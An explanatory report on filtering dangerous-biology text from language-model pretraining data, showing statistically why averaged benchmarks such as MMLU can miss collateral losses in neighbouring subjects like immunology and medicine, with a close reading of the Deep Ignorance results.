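# Why General Benchmarks Miss the Side Effects of Filtering Training Data, and How to Measure Them

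## What data filters remove and what general benchmarks report

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage of development. The model processes text, much of it from the internet, and learns to predict each word from the words before it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. In post-training, developers then train the model on far fewer examples so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests.

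Data filtering means removing selected documents or words from a model's pretraining text. Developers filter out duplicates and poor-quality text, among other things, but this report concerns filters that remove text on dangerous subjects. Bengio and colleagues give the example of virology papers, which might make a model better at assisting with harmful biology. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the training data of an open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most leading laboratories do some filtering of this kind.

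The main argument for filtering is that knowledge is hard to remove from a model after training. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous questions, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusal. They can also try unlearning, which alters a trained model to suppress chosen knowledge, but a short round of further training often restores it. Knowledge that the model never learned is harder to restore. This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability the model never had. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), some developers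 have cited filtering as a justification for releasing weights at all.

### The removed subject and its neighbours

Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot help anyone make a virus more dangerous. The target domain, which the filter should remove, is dangerous virology. The near domain consists of legitimate subjects that share facts, vocabulary or sources with the target, such as immunology, vaccine development and infectious-disease medicine. For example, a team updating the yearly influenza vaccine needs to know how a virus escapes antibodies, and the same information, from the same journals, would interest someone planning an attack.

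Collateral loss occurs when a filter weakens an ability the model should keep. For example, a filter meant to make a model worse at answering questions about enhancing a virus causes collateral loss if the model also gives a nurse worse advice about vaccines for a patient with a weak immune system.

Removing some material is largely uncontroversial. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that developers share filters for content such as bioweapon protocols, since no developer gains from having it in the training text. Few documents are so clear-cut. A review article on coronaviruses may contain one concerning paragraph alongside thirty pages that a medical student should read, and Bengio and colleagues point out that whether a text is harmful depends on its context. The developer has to decide which of this material to remove,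 and software then has to apply that decision to hundreds of millions of documents.

### How a filter decides

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes any document containing a listed term or sends it for review. To build the one in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave a language model 15,231 biology papers with possible relevance to weapons and had it extract technical terms unlikely to appear in everyday text. After a second round of checking, 6,178 terms remained. A term could stay on the list if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled papers came from the target set, so up to 60% could come from general biology. Their published random sample of the terms includes "memory b cells", "inactivated vaccine" and "complement activation", all ordinary vocabulary in immunology or vaccine research.

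A blocklist takes little compute because it only matches strings, but it cannot distinguish a paper on enhancing a virus from a leaflet on vaccination. Many developers therefore add a classifier, a smaller model trained on labelled examples to score how likely each document is to belong to the target domain, and remove every document that scores above a chosen threshold. In the two-stage filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, documents with two or more blocklisted terms went on to a classifier. It scored long documents in chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a slight resemblance to the target domain was enough for removal.

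How much text a filter removes depends on which stages it uses. O'Brien and colleagues used only the blocklist on the pretraining text, and it removed 8.42% of about 410 million documents, or some 34 million. In the text for the final phase of training, which had a larger share of scientific text, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents, and the blocklist followed by the classifier removed 4.96%.

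Filters can also act on individual tokens (words or pieces of words). Rathi and Radford score each token and either exclude the flagged ones from the learning step or replace them with a blank marker. This keeps the rest of the document, whereas a filter that works on whole documents has to discard an entire document to remove one bad paragraph.

### Precision and recall

Recall and precision measure how well a filter sorts documents. Recall is the share of target documents that the filter removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that belong to the target domain. Lowering the removal threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

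A hypothetical corpus of 1,000 documents illustrates the tradeoff. Twenty documents concern dangerous virology, 100 belong to the near domain, and 880 cover other topics. A classifier scores all the documents, and the developer tries two thresholds for removing them.

| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target documents removed (of 20) | 12 | 19 |
| Near-domain documents removed (of 100) | 3 | 30 |
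| Other documents removed (of 880) | 0 | 1 |
| All documents removed | 15 | 50 |
| Recall | 60% | 95% |
| Precision | 80% | 38% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the filter removes few harmless documents but leaves eight dangerous ones in the training text. At 0.2, it leaves only one dangerous document, but it removes 28 more harmless documents, four for each additional dangerous one it catches. At this lower threshold, the filter removes 5% of the whole corpus, but 30% of the near domain and about 0.1% of everything else.

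Recall and precision don't measure where a filter's mistakes fall. A filter that wrongly removed 31 documents at random from law, cookery and other subjects would have the same 38% precision, and probably nobody would notice the gap. Real mistakes cluster near the target because the filter measures resemblance to it. Even within the near domain, the 30 lost documents are those most like dangerous virology, so they will include much of what the corpus held on, say, how viruses evade immunity, and little on hay fever.

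This does not show how much the model loses. Seventy near-domain documents remain, and a fact that appears in many textbooks will still be in the data after a few are removed. Specialised facts that appear in only a handful of papers are more likely to be lost.

Developers who worry about misuse have reason to favor recall over precision. Rathi and Radford note that a model which learns efficiently may pick up a capability from just a few documents that the filter missed. O'Brien and colleagues say they chose to err on the side of removing too much. On a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, their blocklist had 98% recall and 44% precision. The test set was deliberately hard. Over a third of it was target material, and its web pages were ones the blocklist had already flagged, so the 44% is not an estimate of precision across the web.

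### What MMLU measures

Developers first check whether a filter has harmed a model by running general benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that many laboratories use. The best known is MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Its questions come from freely available practice exams and similar sources, and they cover 57 subjects, including professional law, high school geography, marketing, moral scenarios and college biology. The test portion has about 14,000 questions, with at least 100 in each subject.

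Every question has four options. The evaluator shows the model the question and the options, usually after a few solved examples, and counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Accuracy is the percentage of questions answered correctly. Developers usually quote one average over the whole test, in which each subject has only a small weight.

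For the running example, the list of subjects matters as much as the average. MMLU covers virology, which overlaps with the target domain, as well as medical genetics, anatomy, clinical knowledge and two levels of biology. It has no immunology subject, so questions on vaccines or infections can appear only within broader subjects such as virology or professional medicine. Other common benchmarks are even less related to immunology. O'Brien and colleagues also used PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense, HellaSwag, which asks for the likely continuation of an ordinary situation, and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. A model that forgot most of immunology would have no obvious reason to do worse on any of these three.

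Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to show a model's results by subject as well as its average score. They thought the benchmark's breadth and fine division into subjects made it "ideal for identifying a model's blind spots", and they published scores for all 57 subjects.

### Accuracy, chance level and loss

Random guessing on a test with four options per question gives an average score of 25%. If a model scores near that level before filtering, its score has little room to fall, so an unchanged score afterward is uninformative. Multiple-choice tests couldn't show the filter's effect on Rathi and Radford's smaller models because those models were too weak even without filtering.

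Chance level also changes how large a drop looks. If guessing scores 25% and accuracy in a subject falls from 45% to 40%, the model has lost five of its 20 points above chance, or a quarter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports the filtered model's accuracy divided by the unfiltered model's, after subtracting 25 points from each. In this example the result is 15/20, or 0.75, where 1 would mean no change.

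If the questions are carelessly written, a model can score above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested the target domain with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test used as a proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it.

Loss is a more sensitive measure than accuracy. It measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. To compute it, take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Task loss is the loss on the correct answer to a question.

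Task loss can change substantially while accuracy stays the same. Suppose an unfiltered model gives the correct option a probability of 0.70 and each wrong option 0.10, while the filtered model gives the correct option 0.40 and each wrong one 0.20. Both models choose the correct option, so accuracy doesn't reflect the much lower probability the filtered model gives it. Task loss does, rising from 0.36 to 0.92 (using natural logarithms). Accuracy can also exaggerate a small change. When two options are nearly tied, a tiny shift in probability can turn a right answer into a wrong one, which lowers accuracy by a whole question.

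A higher loss does not prove that a model has become less useful. Loss on immunology papers can rise because the model predicts their jargon and phrasing less well, even if it still answers a doctor's question correctly. Rathi and Radford caution that their own method, which excludes tokens from the learning step, acts directly on loss, so comparing filters by loss somewhat favours that kind of filter. They also use questions to test their largest models.

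### The claim that nothing else was lost

The effect of filtering is best measured with a matched pair, two models trained alike except that only one saw filtered data. Comparing a filtered model with some other model of similar size would show little, since the two would differ in many ways at once. With a matched pair, the developer still has to decide what replaces the removed text. Chen and colleagues drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. In one version, O'Brien and colleagues replaced removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. A model that receives harmless biology in place of the removed text may well lose less knowledge of the near domain than one that receives random web pages.

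Matched pairs are expensive. O'Brien and colleagues had a $476,000 computing contract for their pretraining runs, even though their models were much smaller than leading commercial systems. Stella Biderman, who worked on the study, told Fortune that such public research is rare because of the cost and time involved, and that companies reveal little about their own pretraining. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's summary.

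Those summaries tend to use similar wording. Chen and colleagues report "no significant drop" on their tests of harmless abilities, O'Brien and colleagues "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities", and Tse and colleagues, summarising recent studies, "no cost to performance on unrelated tasks". The last two claims are limited to unrelated abilities, so they do not cover a related subject such as immunology. Some developers do test subjects closer to the filter's target. Chen and colleagues did this by scoring MMLU's chemistry and biology questions separately. O'Brien and colleagues reported high school and college biology apart from the rest, as knowledge that is "biologically relevant but benign". They left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because those subjects overlap with the target.

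*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists as an open question whether filtering one domain can have substantial unintended effects on abilities in another. A general benchmark score would be expected to stay flat if the filter harmed no other abilities, but it might also stay flat if the filter damaged a few neighbouring subjects that the benchmark barely samples. A developer who reports no drop on general benchmarks may therefore have shown little about the model's abilities in immunology, vaccines and infectious-disease medicine.

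## Why an average can stay flat while one subject collapses

MMLU's headline score averages over 57 subjects, and each subject counts in proportion to its number of questions. A change in the score is therefore a weighted sum:

change in average = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅₇d₅₇

Here w is a subject's weight, meaning its share of all the questions, and d is the change in accuracy on that subject. The formula is an identity, so it holds whatever caused the changes. It also applies to an average over several benchmarks if each benchmark is treated as a subject. A subject with 1% of the questions can lower the average by at most one percentage point, even if accuracy on it falls from 100% to zero.

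### Biology's share of MMLU

Four MMLU subjects are close to the target of a filter for dangerous biology. EvalScope's *MMLU*, a documentation page for an evaluation toolkit, lists 166 questions in virology, 100 in medical genetics, 144 in college biology and 310 in high school biology. Together they make up 720 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, or 5.1%. Professional law alone has 1,534, more than twice as many.

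Suppose an unfiltered model scores 45% in every subject, close to the 43.9% average that Hendrycks and colleagues measured for the largest version of GPT-3. Suppose a filter prevents the model from learning anything about the four biology subjects, so that it can only guess and scores 25% on them. The average then falls by 5.1% of 20 points, from 45.0% to 44.0%. If accuracy in the four subjects falls by 10 points, halfway to chance, the average falls by 0.5 points. If only virology falls to chance, the average falls by 0.2 points.

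Part of a fall in virology would be intended, and the average gives no way of separating that part from the collateral loss.

### How small a change the average can register

A one-point drop might also be due to chance in which questions are on the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. Another draw would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For questions marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. At 45% accuracy on 14,042 questions, the standard error is 0.42 points.

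An analyst who has only the two models' scores must allow for the error in both. The standard error of the difference is √(0.42² + 0.42²), or 0.59 points. To be significant at the usual 95% level, the difference must exceed 1.96 times that, or about 1.2 points. A complete collapse in all four biology subjects would lower the average by 1.0 point, which is below this threshold.

The analyst can detect smaller differences by comparing the two models' answers question by question. On most questions, the models will both be right or both be wrong. Only the questions where one is right and the other is wrong add noise to the comparison. If these make up a share c of the test's n questions, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(c/n). With c at 20%, the threshold drops to about 0.7 points. This paired test would detect the complete collapse but still miss the 10-point fall.

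The 20% is an assumption, though a reasonable one. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. For a model at 45%, this gives a c of about 25% and a threshold of 0.8 points. Two models trained alike may disagree less often. If they disagreed on 10% of questions, the threshold would be 0.5 points, about as much as a 10-point fall in biology would lower the average. The paired test needs no extra model runs, but it requires each model's result on every question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU* page has these results for 150 models.

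Another option is to give every subject the same weight. The four biology subjects then count for 4/57, or 7%, and their collapse lowers the average by 1.4 points. The noise grows too, because a subject with 100 questions now counts as much as one with 1,534. The unpaired threshold rises to 1.4 points, so the collapse is again borderline.

The smallest fall in biology accuracy that would reach each threshold is the threshold divided by the biology subjects' weight in the average. The figures below assume 45% accuracy throughout, no change outside biology and, for the paired tests, c = 20%.

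| Comparison | Threshold for the score (points) | Fall in biology needed to reach it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, unpaired | 1.2 | 23 |
| All questions, paired | 0.7 | 14 |
| Subjects weighted equally, unpaired | 1.4 | 20 |
| Subjects weighted equally, paired | 0.9 | 13 |
| The 720 biology questions alone, unpaired | 5.1 | 5 |
| The 720 biology questions alone, paired | 3.3 | 3 |

Scoring only the 720 relevant questions and dropping the other 13,322 works best. A score on 720 questions is noisier than one on all 14,042, so it has to fall further before the drop can be told apart from noise, but the other questions no longer dilute the drop. A developer who has run MMLU already has these answers and can make the comparison without another test.

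Splitting the results further makes each score noisier. Virology has only 166 questions, so its unpaired threshold is about 11 points. A developer who checks all 57 subjects separately should also expect about three to cross the 95% threshold by chance, so it is better to choose the subjects of interest before looking at the results.

These thresholds are somewhat optimistic. A real fall equal to a threshold will be statistically significant only about half the time, since the measured fall is as likely to be too small as too large. Miller's formula for planning an evaluation implies that a fall must be about 1.4 times the threshold for a test to detect it four times out of five. For the paired test on all of MMLU, that means a fall of about 21 points in biology, slightly more than the complete collapse. Published standard errors may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting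 Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too low.

### Models near chance level

A model can be at chance level in one subject even when its average is respectable. The largest GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy but only 26% on college chemistry, so college chemistry questions could not have revealed the side effects of a filter aimed at chemical weapons. The next-largest GPT-3, with 13 billion parameters, averaged 26.0% over the whole test.

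This problem is common in filtering research because researchers can afford to train matched pairs only when the models are small. Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values (*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, 2024). After 210 billion tokens of training, the models averaged 25.9% on MMLU.

The same models scored 37.5% on the same questions in cloze format, where the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer without showing it the list of options. The models had evidently learned some of the material but could not yet pick the matching letter from a list. Their cloze scores also rose steadily during training, while their standard scores fluctuated around chance. A larger model, with 13 billion parameters, had a sudden jump in its standard score at around 800 billion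 tokens, and that score stayed above its cloze score from then on. The cloze score is therefore the better one to compare for small matched pairs, because a flat standard score may mean very little.

Madaan and colleagues also scored the models by the probability they gave to the correct answer. Relative to its size, this measure varied much less from run to run than accuracy did on every benchmark where they tried it. But on standard MMLU the average probability was 0.251, almost exactly what guessing would give, so a measure can be very stable and still contain hardly any information about what a model knows.

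### Models near the top of the scale

Leading models now routinely score above 90% on MMLU, according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). Some developers have stopped reporting their scores, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found none for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, has ten options per question, but Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) shows that the top 15 models scored 87% or higher on it by early 2026, and the best scored 91.2%.

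*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest level observed. By that measure, nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks were saturated.

Saturation makes it hard to rank leading models, but it does not by itself hide a loss in a matched pair. If a model scoring 90% on MMLU dropped to chance in the four biology subjects, its average would fall by 3.3 points, well above the unpaired threshold of 0.7 points at that level of accuracy.

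A very high score is a problem because it means the questions have become easy for the model. They mostly test widely repeated facts, which are likely to survive filtering, so a filter could remove much specialized virology without changing any answers on college biology. A 10-point fall in one subject would also go unnoticed in an unpaired comparison, since it moves the average by 0.5 points at any level of accuracy.

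Memorized questions may add to the problem. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that 13.8% of MMLU questions, and 18.1% of those in science and technical subjects, were contaminated, meaning that models may have read them during training. When the researchers changed the surface form of the questions, the accuracy of six models fell by an average of 7 points. A filtered model could therefore still answer a virology question correctly after losing the knowledge behind it, if the filter left the page containing the question in the training text.

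### Variation between training runs

The standard errors above account only for the choice of questions, not for random variation in training. Two models trained on identical data will still differ if they start from different random values or see the data in a different order, so the difference in scores between a matched pair includes this variation as well as the effect of the filter.

The variation between repeated training runs differs a good deal from study to study. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), which compares ways of training models with low-precision arithmetic, repeated one recipe three times for each of two models, using a trillion tokens per run. The gap between the best and worst MMLU scores was about 0.6 points for a model with roughly 30 billion parameters and about 1.3 points for one with 8 billion. The 1.3-point gap is larger than the drop in the overall score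 from a complete collapse in biology. The paper notes that three runs may understate the true variation.

Other results are more reassuring. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three versions of a model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 36.1%, 36.2% and 36.3% on MMLU. The three shared the first 90% of their training and differed only in the data for the last 10%, so they were not independent runs. Madaan and colleagues' ten runs were independent, and their cloze scores had a standard deviation of just 0.12 points, but all ten saw the data in the same order, which removes one source of variation.

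The effect of the random seed also depends on the test. Wang found that changing the seed produced statistically significant differences more often than chance would predict on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, and less often than chance would predict on HellaSwag. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning rather than pretraining, the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark.

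With a single matched pair, a developer cannot tell a small effect of the filter from luck, and even the sign of the measured effect can be wrong. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a change to the training of a model with 3 billion parameters and repeated the comparison with three seeds. The measured effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. Similarly, if a filter lowers a model's MMLU average by one point and luck raises it by one, the model will appear unharmed. Bad luck can also make a harmless filter look damaging. Repeating both runs several times would help separate the filter's effect from luck, but few groups can afford that.

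### Gains that cancel losses

The worked example assumed that only biology scores changed. In practice, scores in every subject will change a little, and a gain in one can offset a loss in another. A 10-point fall across the four biology subjects leaves the MMLU average unchanged if professional law improves by 4.7 points.

Averages over several benchmarks show the same pattern in real models. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on different selections of web text and tested each on nine benchmarks. When they rebalanced the text by topic, the average score rose from 51.6% to 53.7%. But scores fell by 1.3 points on HellaSwag, by 1.3 on WinoGrande (which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to), and by 2.1 on a test of reasoning about social situations. A gain of 8.1 points on an easy set of school science questions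 more than offset these losses. Some of these changes may be noise between runs, but the average alone would not show that any score had fallen.

Filtering can produce gains of this kind because other text has to replace what was removed. Much of the available pretraining text has already been selected by methods that favor common benchmarks. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix of topics that would most improve MMLU, and found one with far more science and technology and more history and health. FineWeb-Edu, a popular filter that selects educational web pages, favors similar topics. Replacing their baseline selection with FineWeb-Edu raised MMLU from 30.3% to 34.3%.

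*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) argues that every data selection method has a target, whether or not its designers chose one, because researchers adjust their methods after looking at benchmark scores. The paper makes the target explicit by ranking documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. Across more than 500 models, this improved results on nine of ten standard tests. Models tuned to those tests did best on them "at the cost of broader capabilities".

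When a developer removes 5% or 8% of a corpus and fills the gap from a pool selected in this way, the replacement text may therefore raise the average slightly and cover part of a loss, though the size of this effect is uncertain. The swap could also lower the average, because the removed documents are often scientific and may have helped the MMLU score more than the text that replaces them. A corpus tuned to MMLU is also rich in science and health, so it may hold enough text close to the removed subject to keep the loss small. These two studies show that the choice of text can move an average by several points, but neither removed dangerous subjects, so they don't show what happens after a safety filter.

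### Subjects outside the benchmark

MMLU has no immunology subject, so immunology's weight in the identity is zero. Questions that touch on it are most likely to be in professional medicine, clinical knowledge and college medicine, which have 710 questions between them. If one in ten of those dealt with vaccines or immunity, a fall in accuracy from 45% to chance on those 71 questions would lower the average by 0.1 points. No realistic improvement in the statistics would make a change that small detectable.

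Standard advice on designing benchmarks can widen such gaps. *Signal and Noise* (2025), an analysis of 30 benchmarks and 375 models, found that dropping the noisiest tasks makes an average over many tasks more reliable. This is sensible for choosing between two general training recipes. But specialized subjects often have few questions and noisy scores, and once dropped, they no longer affect the average.

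### Changed answers behind an unchanged score

Accuracy can also stay level while a model's individual answers change. Researchers have studied this mainly in models compressed by storing the parameters with fewer bits (quantization) or deleting some of them (pruning). *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared compressed models with the originals on seven benchmarks, including MMLU, PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA. Accuracy usually stayed within 1% of the original's, but many answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Storing the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 4 bits per parameter flipped between 3% and 8% of its answers. Flips were generally more common in smaller models and on harder tests.

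The effect also occurs in image recognition. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports on models converted to low-precision formats for use on devices. Even where the conversion preserved accuracy, it changed 2.4 to 4.1% of the models' decisions.

For a filtered model, which subjects the flips are in matters more than how many there are. Suppose the filtered and unfiltered models disagree on 20% of MMLU questions, with 1,404 answers going from right to wrong and another 1,404 from wrong to right. The two averages are identical, but if 120 of the losses and only 48 of the gains are in the four biology subjects, accuracy there has fallen by 10 percentage points. An even spread of gains and losses over all subjects would suggest ordinary noise.

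Research on compression gives some reason to expect uneven losses. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites work by Proskurina and colleagues in which 4-bit compression did the most harm on questions where the original model had little confidence. Models often have similarly low confidence on questions about specialized facts. The pattern may not carry over to filtering, though, because compression alters a model that has already learned the material, while filtering changes what it learns.

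Flip counts also need a baseline, because some flips have nothing to do with the change under study. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes research that counts only the flips beyond those caused by restarting a model, switching the software that runs it or grouping its inputs differently. For data filtering, the natural baseline is the number of flips between two unfiltered models trained with different seeds. If there are no more flips than that between the filtered model and an unfiltered one, in biology as well as in other subjects, the flips are not evidence of collateral loss.

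### Possible losses and actual ones

This arithmetic does not show that filters cause collateral loss. The weights and thresholds are the same whether a filter ruins a model's knowledge of biology or does no harm. A developer who reports a flat average may be right that the filter damaged nothing else.

By these calculations, if a paired test of two models scoring around 45% finds no change in the MMLU average, a complete collapse in all four biology subjects is unlikely unless other subjects improved or random variation in training raised the filtered model's score. For models scoring 90%, the two averages alone make such a collapse implausible. Smaller losses remain possible, as do losses in subjects the benchmark leaves out, such as immunology. Checking for them requires separate scores for the neighboring subjects from matched pairs of models.

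## Benchmark scores with and without filtering

The most detailed public comparisons of filtered and unfiltered models on benchmarks come from two studies released in August 2025. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons, in work later published at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Both groups concluded that the side effects were small. Their results support this fairly well for subjects far from the target domain, but provide much less evidence about subjects close to it.

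### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were English web pages. The last 50 billion were for a final phase, often called annealing, in which developers use better and more specialized text. Half of this text was web pages, 23% was scientific papers, and most of the rest was worked instructions and Wikipedia. The researchers included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would learn enough biology for a filter to have something to remove. They used the same training settings for every model and chose a training length that would bring the unfiltered model to about 50% on WMDP-Bio, their test of the target domain.

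The paper's main results concern two filtered models. The "strong filter" model used the blocklist in both phases, which removed 8 to 9% of documents. The "weak filter" model used the same blocklist in the first phase, but in the last phase the classifier reviewed the flagged documents and cleared nearly half of them. The names are slightly misleading because both models had the same filtering for the first 500 billion tokens.

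The paper's appendix adds two more combinations. All scores below are percentages. The WMDP-Bio multiple-choice column leaves out questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone.

| Filter in first phase | Filter in last phase | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average of these four | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 | 56.05 | 42.97 | 36.34 |
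| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong filter) | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 | 55.53 | 35.37 | 24.44 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (weak filter) | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 | 57.88 | 33.99 | 26.77 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 | 57.37 | 35.25 | 25.74 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 43.16 | 77.20 | 48.86 | 55.67 | 56.22 | 36.75 | 25.19 |

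The filters worked on the target domain. In cloze format, where the prompt leaves out the answer options, all four filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The general scores changed much less. The strong filter lowered the four-benchmark average by 0.5 points, and the weak filter raised it by 1.8.

### Why the weak filter raised the average

Almost all of the weak filter's gain in the four-test average comes from LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts a passage's last word. The model trained with the weak filter scored 7.0 points higher on LAMBADA than the unfiltered model, which adds 1.74 points to the average. The other three tests together add 0.09 points. Without LAMBADA, the averages are 59.0% for the unfiltered model, 59.2% for the weak filter and 58.3% for the strong filter.

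Removing virology papers probably didn't make the model better at finishing passages, because LAMBADA scores vary widely in these models even without filtering. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group that led the project, reports on the unfiltered model's download page, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, that the model's LAMBADA score fell from 63.0% before the final phase to 47.1% after it.

A further check supports the same conclusion. To test whether the filtered models did badly on WMDP-Bio only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions, O'Brien and colleagues briefly trained two models further on about 99,000 such questions. This raised LAMBADA to 61.6% for the unfiltered model and 61.7% for the weak-filter model, nearly eliminating the earlier difference between them.

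In the same check, the unfiltered model scored 51.87% on LAMBADA and 45.70% on MMLU before the extra training, but the main results list it at 47.08% and 44.92%. The weak-filter model's two sets of scores agree to within about 0.2 points on every test. A change in the testing procedure would probably have affected both models, so the two unfiltered baselines may be different checkpoints or training runs. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

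The measured effect of filtering depends on the choice of baseline. Against the baseline in the main results, the weak filter raises the four-test average by 1.8 points and lowers MMLU by 0.1. Against the other baseline, it raises the average by only 0.5 points and lowers MMLU by 1.0. Neither comparison suggests serious damage, but switching baselines changes the MMLU result by 0.9 points, which is larger than the 0.1-point drop in the main results.

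### The strong filter's lower MMLU score

The strong filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points, from 44.92% to 43.21%. In a blog post about the study, O'Brien and colleagues call this a slight regression. The paper's abstract doesn't mention it.

The fall is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, since it exceeds the threshold of about 1.2 points for an unpaired comparison of two models at this level. It is also too large to come from the four biology subjects alone. They make up 5.1% of the questions, so accuracy on them would have had to fall by 33 points, for instance from 58% to chance. If MMLU gave every subject equal weight, the required fall would still be 24 points. A model that scores 45% overall probably doesn't score high enough in biology to fall that far, and the researchers describe the filters' effects on general abilities, including biology, as minor.

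The rest of the fall must therefore come from other subjects or from chance variation in training. Medicine is an obvious candidate, with 845 questions across anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine. If accuracy fell by 15 points across these and the four biology subjects, the MMLU average would drop by 1.7 points. A loss of less than two points in every subject would produce the same drop, so readers can't distinguish the two patterns from the average alone.

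Chance could also explain much of the difference in scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained only one model per filter setting, so we can't see how much scores vary between identical runs. The scores from before the final phase of training give a rough idea. EleutherAI lists MMLU at 42.80% for the unfiltered model, 43.46% with the blocklist alone and 41.04% with the blocklist and classifier. The classifier can only spare documents that the blocklist has flagged, so adding it means fewer documents are removed. Yet the model trained with both scored 2.4 points lower than the one with the blocklist alone, and it's hard to see how the filter could have caused this.

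A fifth filtered model follows the same pattern. Its classifier used a much higher threshold, which removed 0.94% of documents in the first phase and 2.02% in the last. Its final MMLU score was 0.8 points below the unfiltered model's, a bigger drop than the 0.1 points with the weak filter, even though its filter removed far less text.

One pattern does suggest that filtering causes a real drop in performance. The four filtered models in the table come from two first-phase models, each of which went through the final phase twice, once with the blocklist alone and once with the classifier added. The blocklist alone gave the lower MMLU score both times, by 1.6 and 0.75 points. Most of the documents removed from the final phase were scientific papers, and a model that sees fewer of these might well do worse on an exam with many science questions. This explanation is plausible, but two comparisons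 are too few to confirm it.

### Biology and medicine

O'Brien and colleagues scored MMLU's high school and college biology questions separately to check for unintended losses in knowledge close to the filtered topic. This is the study's most relevant general benchmark result, but they published it only as a bar chart, with no numbers in the text or tables. Readers can see roughly how each model scored but can't calculate the loss.

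Even exact figures would leave some doubt, because the two subjects have 454 questions between them. For models scoring near 45%, an unpaired comparison could detect only falls of about 6.5 points or more. A paired comparison could detect falls of about 4 points if the models disagreed on a fifth of the questions. Anyone can run the paired test, because EleutherAI has released the trained models and many training checkpoints.

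The questions are also rather easy for this purpose. High school and college biology mostly test widely repeated facts, so a good score is evidence that the model kept the basics, but little evidence that it kept specialized knowledge found mainly in research papers, such as how vaccines are matched to new strains of influenza.

The researchers used the other 53 subjects of MMLU as a control, which they call "No-Bio" and describe as "substantially disjoint from the data we filter". But it still includes anatomy, clinical knowledge and both medicine subjects. The paper's random samples of removed documents include a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, and a report on immune cells that attack transplanted lungs. Such text is closer to the medical subjects in the control than to much of high school biology.

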